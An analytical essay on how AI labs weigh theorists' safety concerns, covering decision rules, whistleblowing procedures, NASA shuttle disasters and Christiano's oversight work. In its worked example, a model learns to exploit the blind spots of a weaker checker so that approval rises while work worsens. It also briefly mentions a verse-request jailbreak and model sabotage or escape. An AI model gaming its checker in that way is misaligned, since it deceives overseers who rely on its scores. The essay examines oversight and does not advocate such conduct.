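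A company can also put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks, does this in one situation. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company says it will require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" and will delay development as needed. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

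Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge in its new policy, released in February 2026. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". That reason has nothing to do with whether theorists are usually right, because a lab can accept an argument about a future danger and still decline to act on it alone.

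### Explaining success and predicting failure

Theorists who cannot explain why a technology works may still know how it will fail. Dan Roberts, a theoretical physicist who joined OpenAI, compares deep learning with steam engines in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*. Engineers built the engines long before physicists could derive temperature and pressure from the motion of molecules. Yet in 1824 Sadi Carnot, who thought heat was a kind of fluid, worked out that a heat engine's maximum efficiency depends only on the temperatures it works between. In modern terms, the maximum is 1 − C/H, where H and C are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides, measured from absolute zero. At 450 and 300 degrees, no engine can turn more than a third of its heat into work.

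Carnot had the wrong explanation of heat but could still rule out many engine designs. Similarly, an AI theorist might be unable to explain why a model writes good code but still correctly predict that it will exploit a badly chosen reward. That prediction requires only that training favors high scores and that the scores differ from what people want.

Predictions of failure can also be useful at a lower accuracy than suggestions for training models. A lab may be glad it listened to all of a theorist's warnings about disaster even if only one in 20 is right, whereas engineers would waste most of the time they spent on the same person's training suggestions at that success rate.

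But theorists' warnings also need to be scored, and many are too vague for that. "The model will exploit its reward" leaves out when this will happen and how much damage it will do, and someone who issues enough warnings will eventually be right about something. A lab could count a warning as a success only if the theorist had written down in advance which results would prove it wrong. Theorists who want more standing could do this even if labs don't change how they treat them.

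Alignment theory has also had few researchers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and plausibly 100,000 people working on AI's abilities. This shortage could excuse alignment theory's modest results, but the essay also criticized many of the 300 for doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real models. Researchers who avoid working systems are partly to blame for their field's lack of results.

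### Kaplan, Roberts and Carlsmith

Several people with theoretical backgrounds have done well at frontier labs. Kaplan is the most senior example. According to *Jared Kaplan, PhD*, a profile by the Hertz Foundation, which awarded him a fellowship in 2005, he spent the first 15 years of his career as a theoretical physicist. He later helped build GPT-3 and OpenAI's programming model Codex, and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which he co-founded.

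The profile says that Kaplan's work on scaling laws "revolutionized the AI industry". Those laws were curves that he and his colleagues fitted to experimental results. They found that the loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5 percent. To explain the curves, Kaplan and Utkarsh Sharma proposed that the size of the exponent is roughly 4/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Kaplan became famous in the industry for the curves rather than the explanation, and a lab can use the curves to plan a training run even if the explanation is wrong.

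Kaplan's training in physics probably still helped. Physicists often look for simple laws that hold over a huge range of sizes, and a computer scientist comparing two network designs might not have thought to look for one. But Kaplan gained standing by finding a law in measurements and then helping to build large models. As a co-founder, Kaplan also did not have to win a promotion from a committee of experimenters.

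Kaplan took over from McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, according to the website AI Productivity. The governance section of Anthropic's current policy does not name the officer. Under that policy, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models and, with the chief executive, gives final approval to the company's risk reports. A theoretical physicist has therefore held one of the most powerful safety posts at any lab, which counts against the idea that labs exclude theorists from authority. But Kaplan had been producing experimental results for years by then.

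Roberts is a better example of a lab hiring someone for theory. He had a doctorate from MIT and had done research at the Institute for Advanced Study. He had also written *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* with Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin. The book starts from networks so wide that their behavior is easy to calculate, then adds corrections that depend mainly on the ratio of depth to width. For a network with 10 layers of 1,000 units, the ratio is 0.01, so the corrections are small.

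Roberts recorded the Sequoia Capital interview on his second-to-last day at the firm, before he joined OpenAI or knew what he would work on there. He said he was excited to join because he thought ideas could still have "high leverage" beyond making models larger. He then became a core contributor to the reasoning model o1. OpenAI hired him when he was known for theory, but the interview's introduction presents his work on o1 as his main achievement there.

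Roberts thinks of theory and experiment as parts of the same work. In physics, he said, people come up with a model, test it, collect data and revise the model in a "tight feedback loop". He thinks this method suits deep learning because researchers can run many experiments. He distinguishes it from traditional theoretical computer science and from "just being an awesome engineer". The success of physicists in labs may therefore be weak evidence about the prospects of someone who only writes proofs.

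Anthropic has hired at least one person known mainly for conceptual argument. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes his move from a foundation, where he led a team that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. At Anthropic he would help design Claude's character and its constitution, which describes how the model should behave. He didn't need a famous experiment to get the job, but his work still shapes a product, and Anthropic can see how Claude behaves after training on what he and his colleagues write.

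These three careers show that people with a background in theory can succeed at frontier labs, but not how likely they are to, because nobody has counted the equally able theorists who applied and failed, or who joined a lab and never became known.

### When a theoretical concern is worth checking

A theorist's concern can be worth checking even if a manager doubts it. Suppose the concern has a 5 percent chance of being right, ignoring it would lose 1,000 units if it is, and a check uses 10 units. Ignoring the concern then has an expected loss of 50 units. If the check is always accurate and fixing the problem uses no further resources, checking saves 40 units on average. Checking would break even if the concern had a 1 percent chance of being right.

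Real checks make mistakes, and fixes cost money and time. The value of a check is then

V = ps(L − F) − (1 − p)fF − c,

where p is the chance that the concern is right, L is the loss it would cause, and c is the cost of the check. A real problem has a chance s of being found, and f is the chance of a false alarm when there is no problem. F is the cost of the fix, which the lab pays whenever the check reports a problem. In the table, a "flawed" check finds half of real problems and raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there is none.

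| Chance of being right | Loss | Check | Cost of fix | Average gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | Perfect | 0 | 40 |
| 1% | 1,000 | Perfect | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 1,000 | Flawed | 100 | 3 |
| 2% | 1,000 | Flawed | 100 | −11 |
| 5% | 10,000 | Flawed | 100 | 228 |

In the third row, checking is barely worthwhile. Making the fix without a check would be a mistake, because the fix takes 100 units and the concern causes an average loss of only 50. A manager can therefore agree to investigate a concern but reasonably refuse to delay a model until the results are in.

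*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* disputes many arguments by Yudkowsky, a theorist who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, but still puts the chance of doom at around 5 percent. That figure covers every way AI could lead to disaster, so the author would presumably give any single concern a lower chance.

Critics and defenders of theory disagree about nearly every number in the formula. Defenders think the loss, L, is enormous, because a lab might not get a second chance after losing control of a system. Critics expect most failures to be small enough for a lab to notice and repair, and they worry that a theorist can make any concern look urgent by naming a large enough loss. With a loss of a million units and a perfect check, a chance of one in 100,000 would be enough to break even.

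They also disagree about s. Experimenters trust tests on present models to reveal problems in later ones, while safety theorists think such tests will miss the most dangerous problems. If no available check can detect a problem, s is zero and checking is a waste of money, however likely the concern is to be right. The theorist then has to argue for a better check or for building the system more slowly. Slowing down raises F by an amount that depends on what rival labs do in the meantime.

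Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a similar disagreement. He thinks Anthropic looks good to people who believe AI's dangers are difficult but manageable with the company's methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. Guessing at people's motives does not settle the question, because either belief can be convenient. Someone who believes ordinary deep learning will make AI safe can take a prestigious, well-paid job with a clear conscience, and someone who favors theory can avoid competing in a very crowded field.

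Theory's record at improving models gives a manager good reason to doubt a theorist's plan for a training run. It is weaker evidence about p, the probability that a theorist's warning is correct, because reasoning like Carnot's can succeed where a full explanation fails. Even a low p can justify a check that takes few resources. The labs' case for favoring experimenters is therefore much stronger for deciding how to train models than for deciding which dangers to investigate.

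A lab could still receive more concerns than it can check. Suppose it receives 100, each with a 5 percent chance of being right, and missing a real problem causes the same loss of 1,000 units. The lab has only enough staff for 20 perfect checks, which use 10 units each. About five of the concerns are real. If the lab picks 20 at random, it finds one real problem on average, for a net gain of 800 units.

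Now suppose a good judge could see that 20 of the concerns each have a 17 percent chance of being right and the other 80 only 2 percent. There are still about five real problems in total, but checking the best 20 concerns finds 3.4 of them on average and gains 3,200 units. That is 2,400 units more than checking 20 at random, a difference 12 times the cost of the checks. Checking each of the other 80 would still gain 10 units on average, so the lab would also benefit from training more people to do the checking. If managers instead rank the concerns by how much they admire the people who raised them, they will do no better than random choice unless the qualities they admire also make people better at foreseeing danger.

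## How standing affects which safety concerns are heard

Managers can only rank the concerns that reach them. Before a warning gets to a meeting where someone could act on it, the person who thought of it has to decide to speak, win over a senior colleague and usually produce evidence. These steps are easier for people whose colleagues already respect them. Labs don't publish records of what happens to staff concerns, so most of the evidence comes from hospitals, airlines, NASA and the labs' written policies.

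### From an idea to a decision

Suppose a lab plans to reward an AI model whenever a weaker model checks and approves its work. A theorist on the safety team thinks the plan will backfire. Once the stronger model can predict which errors the checker misses, it can earn the reward by making only those errors, which may be easier than making none. The approval rate would then rise while the work got worse. The concern is theoretical because the lab's current models cannot predict the checker well enough for anyone to see the problem.

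The theorist could only have this idea after hearing about the plan, and people with low standing may hear less about plans. Anthropic promises to show the complete version of each risk report to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version to all staff with ordinary clearance. But these reports come out only every three to six months. A theorist who isn't invited to planning meetings may learn of a decision after engineers have spent months building on it, or may write a careful critique of a version the lab has already dropped. Colleagues then have a reason to think the theorist is out of touch and leave them out of the next meeting too.

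A theorist who speaks up usually needs a senior sponsor to take the concern to the decision-makers. The sponsor will probably ask for a demonstration, which takes chips and engineers, and the result then has to persuade the decision-makers. Suppose a respected engineer has an 80 percent chance of getting through each of five steps: speaking up, finding a sponsor, getting the resources, producing a convincing result and persuading the decision-makers. About 33 percent of that engineer's concerns would lead to action, compared with 8 percent for a theorist with a 60 percent chance at each step.

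These numbers are invented. Every lab needs some way to drop weak concerns, so the gap does harm only to the extent that the theorist's concerns deserve to succeed more often than they do.

### Deciding whether to speak

Organizational researchers use the word "voice" for raising a problem with people who can act on it. Before speaking up, a person weighs the chance of changing anything against the consequences of being wrong or annoying a superior. Low standing makes change less likely and the consequences more serious, so a theorist might keep quiet about something that a respected engineer would mention casually.

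*Making it safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) summarizes status characteristics theory, which the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues developed. The theory holds that people judge one another's ability partly by characteristics that carry prestige. Some of these, such as age and gender, affect judgments in many settings, while others, such as professional training, suggest skill at a particular task. People with a valued characteristic are asked for their opinion more often and given more benefit of the doubt. Those without it tend to underrate their own contribution and speak less, so their colleagues have fewer chances to find out what they know.

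Programming skill is a sensible guide to whose opinion matters when a training run has crashed. Berger's theory predicts that colleagues will also use it to judge whose opinion matters on whether a model will learn to exploit its checker, even though it is a poor guide there, unless something shows them that it is irrelevant.

Nembhard and Edmondson tested part of this in intensive care units for newborns (NICUs), where doctors rank above nurses and nurses above respiratory therapists. Between July 2003 and May 2004, they surveyed staff at 23 units in the United States and Canada and received 1,440 responses, 46 percent of those they sought. Staff rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with statements such as "Members of this NICU are able to bring up problems and tough issues." The average rating measures psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up without suffering for it.

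Doctors reported more psychological safety than nurses, who reported more than respiratory therapists. The published correlations imply that doctors scored about half a point higher than everyone else, which is roughly half the typical spread between individuals. The gap was smaller in units where nurses and therapists said the doctors in charge invited and valued their opinions. Differences in this inclusiveness accounted for 55 percent of the variation in psychological safety between units.

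This is good evidence that rank and feeling safe are correlated, but weaker evidence about causes. The same nurses and therapists rated both the doctors' behavior and their own sense of safety, so a generally happy unit would score well on both. The units had all joined a program to improve care, and only 58 percent of those invited took part. The survey also didn't record who spoke up or whether their concerns were correct.

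A survey published by Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote in 2012 measured more directly whether people speak up. About 1,750 crew members at a European airline recalled staying silent in roughly half of the situations in which they thought they should have spoken up. Captains, the highest-ranking crew members, stayed silent least often.

Many theorists learn to run experiments, which can raise their standing in a lab, whereas nurses rarely become doctors. Research managers could also follow the inclusive doctors' example with little effort, by asking theorists for their opinions before announcing their own and responding to their arguments even when rejecting them.

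### Finding a sponsor

A senior researcher who sponsors a warning risks their own reputation. If they back five that come to nothing, they will have trouble getting attention for a sixth, so it is safer to back people whose judgment colleagues already trust. A theorist without that trust needs a sponsor with time to work through the argument, and senior people have little. When Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki ranked about 300 projects at OpenAI, they could have spent only a few minutes on most of them.

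The sponsor also has to retell the argument, often in a sentence or two. "The model may learn to exploit the checker once it can predict the checker's mistakes" easily becomes "the model may cheat", and a manager can answer that the current model isn't cheating. A theorist with high standing is more likely to be present to correct the summary. Jared Kaplan, who held Anthropic's top safety post after a career in theoretical physics, needed no sponsor.

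Needing a sponsor still has some value as a test. If a theorist cannot persuade even one sympathetic senior colleague after a long conversation, the argument may well be flawed.

### Columbia and the demand for proof

The space shuttle Columbia accident shows what can happen when people need evidence to get permission to collect evidence. On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but the film did not show how much damage the foam had done. Some engineers wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit.

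The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for such images by NASA engineers or managers, and at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. The first request went to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who had a Top Secret clearance and knew how to ask the military for pictures. He agreed to look into it. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, later asked whether anyone had a formal requirement for images. She found none and stopped the effort without asking the engineers who were analyzing the strike.

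Those engineers had to show that they needed the images, but they could not show how serious the damage was without them. The board observed that they had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. They fell back on a formula called Crater, which other engineers had fitted to tests with debris, but the piece of foam had about 400 times the volume of the test pieces. Crater predicted that the foam could have gone through the shuttle's protective tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the formula usually overestimated damage. They told managers that the shuttle could land safely, and most of their doubts dropped out as the message went up the hierarchy.

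Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote an email calling the refusal to seek images close to irresponsible, but never sent it. On February 1 Columbia broke apart on its way home, and all seven astronauts died. That summer investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

A commentary in Today on that test blamed the assumption that a critical system is safe until something indicates otherwise. It traced the loss of Challenger, the disappearance of four Mars probes in 1999 and the Hubble telescope's misshapen mirror to the same mistake. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described both managers and engineers as overconfident and often bureaucratic, and found that they had followed complicated rules instead of the basics of safety. The board had expected NASA to have a vigorous safety organization, but found one that was barely holding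 together.

Columbia's engineers were in a better position than the theorist with the checker because the wing existed, and a photograph might have settled the matter in a day. The theorist is worried about a model that nobody has trained yet, so if a manager demands direct evidence, no one can provide it.

### Which concerns can pass a demonstration

The theorist can still try an indirect test. A small team could train a fairly capable model against a deliberately weak checker and see whether the remaining errors are mostly ones the checker cannot detect. If they aren't, the model may just be too weak to predict what the checker will catch. If the team then trains a model to exploit the checker, critics can say that the team created the problem. Both objections are reasonable, and together they could be used to dismiss almost any experiment on the subject.

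Some concerns are easy to demonstrate. Someone who thinks a model will give instructions for making a weapon when the request is written in verse can show it in an afternoon. A lab that requires demonstrations will therefore hear mainly about dangers that its current models can exhibit.

For example, suppose staff raise 50 concerns about present models and 50 about future ones, and 10 percent of each group are real. Experiments detect 80 percent of the real problems in present models but only 10 percent of those in future models, and they never raise a false alarm. On average, the lab confirms four problems in present models and half a problem in future ones. Almost 90 percent of the confirmed problems concern present models, although both groups contained the same number of real problems.

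An experiment that finds no problem is also stronger evidence against a concern about present models than against one about future models. It lowers the chance that a concern about present models is real from 10 percent to about 2 percent, because the experiment would probably have found a real problem. For a concern about future models, the chance falls only from 10 percent to about 9 percent. Managers who drop both concerns after such a result are treating the second as though the experiment would probably have detected that problem too.

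Theorists may respond to low standing by changing what they study. One who needs results for a performance review could drop a problem with future systems and study a smaller flaw in today's models. This may be useful work, but colleagues could then hear fewer warnings about future systems and wrongly conclude that there is less danger.

Standing also affects the quality of the experiment. Chips tend to go to people with earlier successes, and an engineer can gain more credit by making training faster than by testing someone else's worry. A theorist with little influence may get a smaller model, a borrowed engineer and time for only a few runs. If the problem appears in one run out of five, three runs will miss it about half the time, and 20 runs about 1 percent of the time. A poor experiment can leave the theorist worse off than no experiment, because people will remember that someone looked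 for the problem and found nothing.

### The decision meeting

On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would stiffen in the unusual cold. After NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that the managers had wanted proof that launching was unsafe.

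The engineers had better evidence than they presented. All four earlier launches with joints at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or colder had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 launches at 66 degrees or warmer. But their charts that night mainly covered launches with damage, some of which had been warm, so the pattern was hard to see. They might have found the pattern with more time, or with a manager who helped them make their strongest case.

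Challenger and Columbia are imperfect analogies for the labs because the people managers failed to hear were engineers. The two cases show that technical skill doesn't guarantee that managers will listen when someone else controls the decision, but they aren't evidence that organizations prefer builders to theorists. Both groups of engineers were also worried about existing hardware, and Thiokol's could point to damage from real flights. Because investigators study disasters, these cases don't show how often such warnings are right. That would require also counting the many worries NASA's engineers surely raised before flights that ended safely.

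The cases are more useful as illustrations of the burden of proof. Suppose everyone at a lab meeting agrees that the checking plan has a 10 percent chance of failing badly. The plan goes ahead if the rule is to stop only when failure is more likely than not, but not if the rule is to proceed only when the chance of failure is below 1 percent. The choice of rule decides the outcome for any estimate between 1 and 50 percent, yet people may never discuss that choice. An admired researcher who says "I'd want to see this ruled out first" can change the rule for everyone present, while a junior theorist who says the same thing may seem to be trying to block the project.

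A lab can instead choose a rule in advance. Anthropic (2026) describes a case from February in its log of changes to its safety policy. At the time, if a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research, the policy required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took judgments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so nobody had to prove that the model was over the threshold before the company explained why it thought the risk was acceptable.

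The log also shows that some tests rely heavily on guesswork. An early version of the policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic reported that in one area it could not predict the margin with confidence and had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead. It judged the risk to be minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. This is a theoretical argument, and the company accepted it as a reason to go ahead. A theorist arguing for caution could fairly ask the company to judge their argument by the same standard.

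Putting the whole burden of proof on the people who want to proceed also causes problems. No one can prove that a large model is safe in every respect, so anyone with a worry could stop any release. A workable rule might require a written answer to each serious concern, backed by stronger evidence when the possible harm is greater.

### Safety officers and written dissent

A lab can make rank matter less by making someone responsible for hearing concerns. At Anthropic, staff can report breaches of the safety policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so an employee with no sponsor can approach someone with authority. But the officer is also a senior insider and can study only a limited number of arguments.

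Other labs have less clear arrangements, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies. The index recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer, because outsiders cannot tell which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. It also recommends removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to override the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group.

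Written dissent would help a theorist more than a chance to speak in a meeting, because decision-makers could read a long argument in full instead of relying on someone else's summary. Anthropic comes closest to having a procedure for this. Its staff comment on drafts of each risk report, and their comments go to the chief executive and the safety officer before the final decision. The comments then go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that it adds little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the trust must both approve the report. However, the policy does not promise critics a reply.

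Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who disagree with a technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel reviews it, a senior official issues a written decision, and the employee can then appeal. This process suits theoretical concerns well because the employee only has to argue that a decision was wrong, without accusing anyone of misconduct.

The index also recommends that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make the thresholds in their safety policies measurable. Executives would find it harder to argue their way past a numerical limit. But theoretical concerns could also become harder to raise, because nobody knows how to quantify the risk that a future model will deceive its overseers. A lab would need both measurable thresholds and a separate way to consider dangers they don't cover.

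### Anonymous reports

An anonymous report hides its author's rank unless colleagues recognize the argument. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff use an anonymous line to report "AI Safety Concerns", which it defines as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could cause harm. Its examples include emerging risks from new abilities. Employees do not need an experiment or evidence of wrongdoing to make a report, so the theorist's worry about the checker would qualify.

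When an employee raises a safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team and technical experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may send the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. It aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 calendar days, but for safety concerns it promises only to tell the employee when the review is over. A theorist could therefore learn that the right people considered an argument without learning why they rejected it.

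Anthropic's published procedure is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it would not obviously help someone who thinks the company is following the policy but the policy is inadequate. Since March 2026, the published version has also let staff make informal inquiries about possible breaches. Employees can report to the safety officer or to an executive who doesn't work for the officer, and the board gets a quarterly summary. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies. Its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (December 2025) noted that complaints about the safety officer, then Kaplan, went to the company's president. Now at least one board member must receive them.

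The Future of Life Institute scored each company's arrangements on 29 points, using evidence available by June 3, 2026.

| Lab | Whistleblowing policy | Route for safety concerns | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public, but covers only breaches of its safety policy | Safety officer, another executive or an anonymous line | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Not public | Channels in Google's code of conduct | 5.6 |
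| OpenAI | Public | Normal discussion, Compliance or an anonymous line | 5.4 |
| Meta | Available to staff but not to the public | Procedure for catastrophic risks still in development | 4.7 |
| xAI | Not public | Government agencies, for imminent threats to public safety | 1.0 |

The graders scored companies on their documents and gave zero wherever they found no information. At least one score looks too harsh. OpenAI received zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy allows the company to exchange messages with an anonymous reporter. The differences among the top three are too small to mean much.

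### Outside reviewers and the law

Outside experts are less likely to care who has prestige inside a lab. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model above the company's threshold for automating AI research and its public version leaves out important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They judge the reasoning as well as the evidence, and the company asks them to publish their views within 30 days. This arrangement suits theoretical concerns better than any other at the labs, because a reviewer can object to a bad argument without producing a failed test.

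Most outside reviewers instead test finished models, which mainly reveals problems that experiments can show. These reviewers also work on the company's terms. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers need its approval to publish pre-release findings, and that outside tests finish only after many of its own staff have started using the model. METR, one of the testers, published its own findings and reported that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions. Google DeepMind summarizes its testers' main findings itself and makes the final decision on what appears.

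California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects employees who go outside the company to report that a developer has broken the law, including by not following its own published safety framework. If no one has broken the law, only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The danger must be that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control, would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

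Under SB 53, an employee needs only good faith to use the company's anonymous channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" there is a danger to be protected from retaliation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that this standard could deter people, because the risks of AI are new and uncertain and the harm is hard to calculate. A theorist would have to argue that a flaw in a checking plan creates a specific danger of a model escaping control, perhaps years later. They could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and then find that a court considers the argument too speculative.

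SB 53 does not protect contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is 0.002 percent of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large" under the law. A whistleblower can also sue for damages, which is probably the bigger deterrent.

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies lobbied against legislation with whistleblower protections, arguing that it could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic endorsed one such bill, SB 53, before it became law. Its policy also rules out contracts that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

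### Whether the procedures work

There is hardly any evidence that these procedures change decisions. All nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* scored zero both for measuring how well their reporting systems work and for having an independent body certify them. AIWI's campaign asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Karl Koch, one of the group's leaders, describes a second level of transparency, where companies also publish how often staff use internal channels and what happens to their reports. Anthropic has committed to monitoring its system and once gave METR some informal figures, but no lab appears to publish such statistics regularly.

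In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judges that the new policy significantly or partly addresses eight of the group's 13 recommendations, but it found no way to appeal a decision and no sign that anyone tracks results. The lack of an appeal may matter most for a theorist, because an argument that one expert dismisses quickly may persuade another who has more time.

Figures from finance suggest that internal reporting can be risky. According to AIWI, 75 percent of successful whistleblowers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 had first reported inside their companies, but people who had done so made up 95 percent of the retaliation cases that the commission documented. The two figures cover different groups, so they allow only a rough comparison, in which an internal reporter would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as someone who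 went straight to the commission. Part of the gap exists because a company cannot easily punish a report it doesn't know about. Most of these people were also reporting possible crimes, while a theorist is usually disputing a technical judgment and may face nothing worse than a reputation for being difficult.

The Future of Life Institute's standard of good practice is that at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but the institute cites no anonymous survey on this from any of the five labs in the table. A lab that ran one could compare the answers of theorists and engineers. It could also ask whether people had kept a concern to themselves in the past year, which a count of reports would not show.

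## What happened to theoretical safety concerns inside labs

The labs' written procedures produce few public records, so the best evidence of how they treat theoretical concerns comes from cases that staff or reporters have described. The older cases mostly involve OpenAI, perhaps because its former employees have been the most willing to talk. In nearly all of them, money and competition could explain the outcome at least as well as prestige.

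### Christiano's plan for overseeing smarter systems

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist by training, worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He was mainly concerned that people would be unable to supervise an AI system once its work became too complicated for them to judge. His proposed solution, iterated amplification, starts with a model that imitates a person working for a short time. A person then splits a hard task among, for example, ten copies of the model and combines their answers. A new model learns to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats. Each new model is meant to handle more work than the last.

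Christiano argued that if imitating people is safe, combining many imitators can be safe too. Ngo, in *What just happened?*, agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that the hard part of the problem is hidden in how the imitators interact. Imitators that are harmless individually can still produce a harmful decision together if none of them sees the whole of it.

Two colleagues had similar plans around 2018. Geoffrey Irving proposed that AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, proposed that AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems. However, all three researchers mostly worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, one model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and another model is rewarded for answers that the first scores highly. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI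 and DeepMind used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. By 2022 OpenAI had used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which followed instructions much better.

RLHF does not solve Christiano's original problem. Anyone can see whether a backflip looks right, but people can't reliably compare two answers if they can't follow one of them.

Ngo argues that the theory and the engineering separated immediately. The case for amplification relied on imitation being safe, yet the papers on language models all added reinforcement learning because it performed better. He thinks someone with enough foresight who cared only about making AI more capable would have done much the same work. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on overseeing stronger systems, and says neither went very far.

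Christiano has defended the work on RLHF by arguing that it did little to speed up the race. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He also thinks avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, letting easy improvements pile up like "dry tinder" and making progress more sudden once investors noticed.

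Ngo disputes both points. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a model with 175 billion. Ngo believes the larger model had also been trained on sample answers, which matters because an unmodified GPT-3 would have been a much weaker baseline. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, objected that the small model had been trained on the preferences of the people judging it. Ngo also replies that people could use the tinder argument to excuse speeding up almost anything, and that early progress in AI normally leads to more progress later.

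The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems that people cannot easily check, replied to Ngo in the comments. The team leader agreed that the tinder argument looks bad in retrospect but thought Christiano was right to begin with RLHF. If researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debate itself had helped or only the human judgments it used. The team leader also wanted a more careful accounting of the good safety research had done before concluding that it had made things worse.

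The simplest explanation for this case is that people could build RLHF right away, while no one knew how to build amplification. Low standing does not explain it well, because Ngo calls Christiano the most influential of OpenAI's alignment researchers, and the company gave his group models and engineers. Commercial pressure does not explain the early work either, because OpenAI sold no language model until 2020, but it probably mattered more by the time of InstructGPT, which OpenAI offered to paying customers.

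Christiano's standing helped him less when he argued for restraint. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed the plan to scale up OpenAI's language models, while Dario Amodei, who ran the safety team, argued that good safety research required stronger models. Neither could prove he was right, and the work went ahead with Amodei leading it. Ngo has found no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from those years, so outsiders had little chance to learn that a respected theorist had disagreed.

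### Aaronson and the text watermark

Scott Aaronson, a prominent quantum computing theorist, took a two-year leave from the University of Texas in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Leike and Ilya Sutskever recruited him. He worried, among other things, that students could pass off a model's essays as their own and that propagandists could produce endless text that looked human. He designed a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that would show whether a passage came from OpenAI's model.

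A language model gives each possible next word a probability and normally picks one at random. With Aaronson's method, a secret key and the last few words determine a number between 0 and 1 for each possible next word. The model picks the word with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability and r is its number. Each word still appears with its original probability, so readers notice no difference.

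Someone with the key can work out r for every word in a passage and add up the values of ln(1/(1 − r)). Ordinary text scores about 1 per word. If the model had been choosing between two equally likely words each time, the average would be 1.5, so a 400-word passage would score about 600 instead of 400. Chance usually moves the score of ordinary text by only about 20, so the difference would be unmistakable. The method detects nothing where the model has only one plausible next word, as in a famous quotation.

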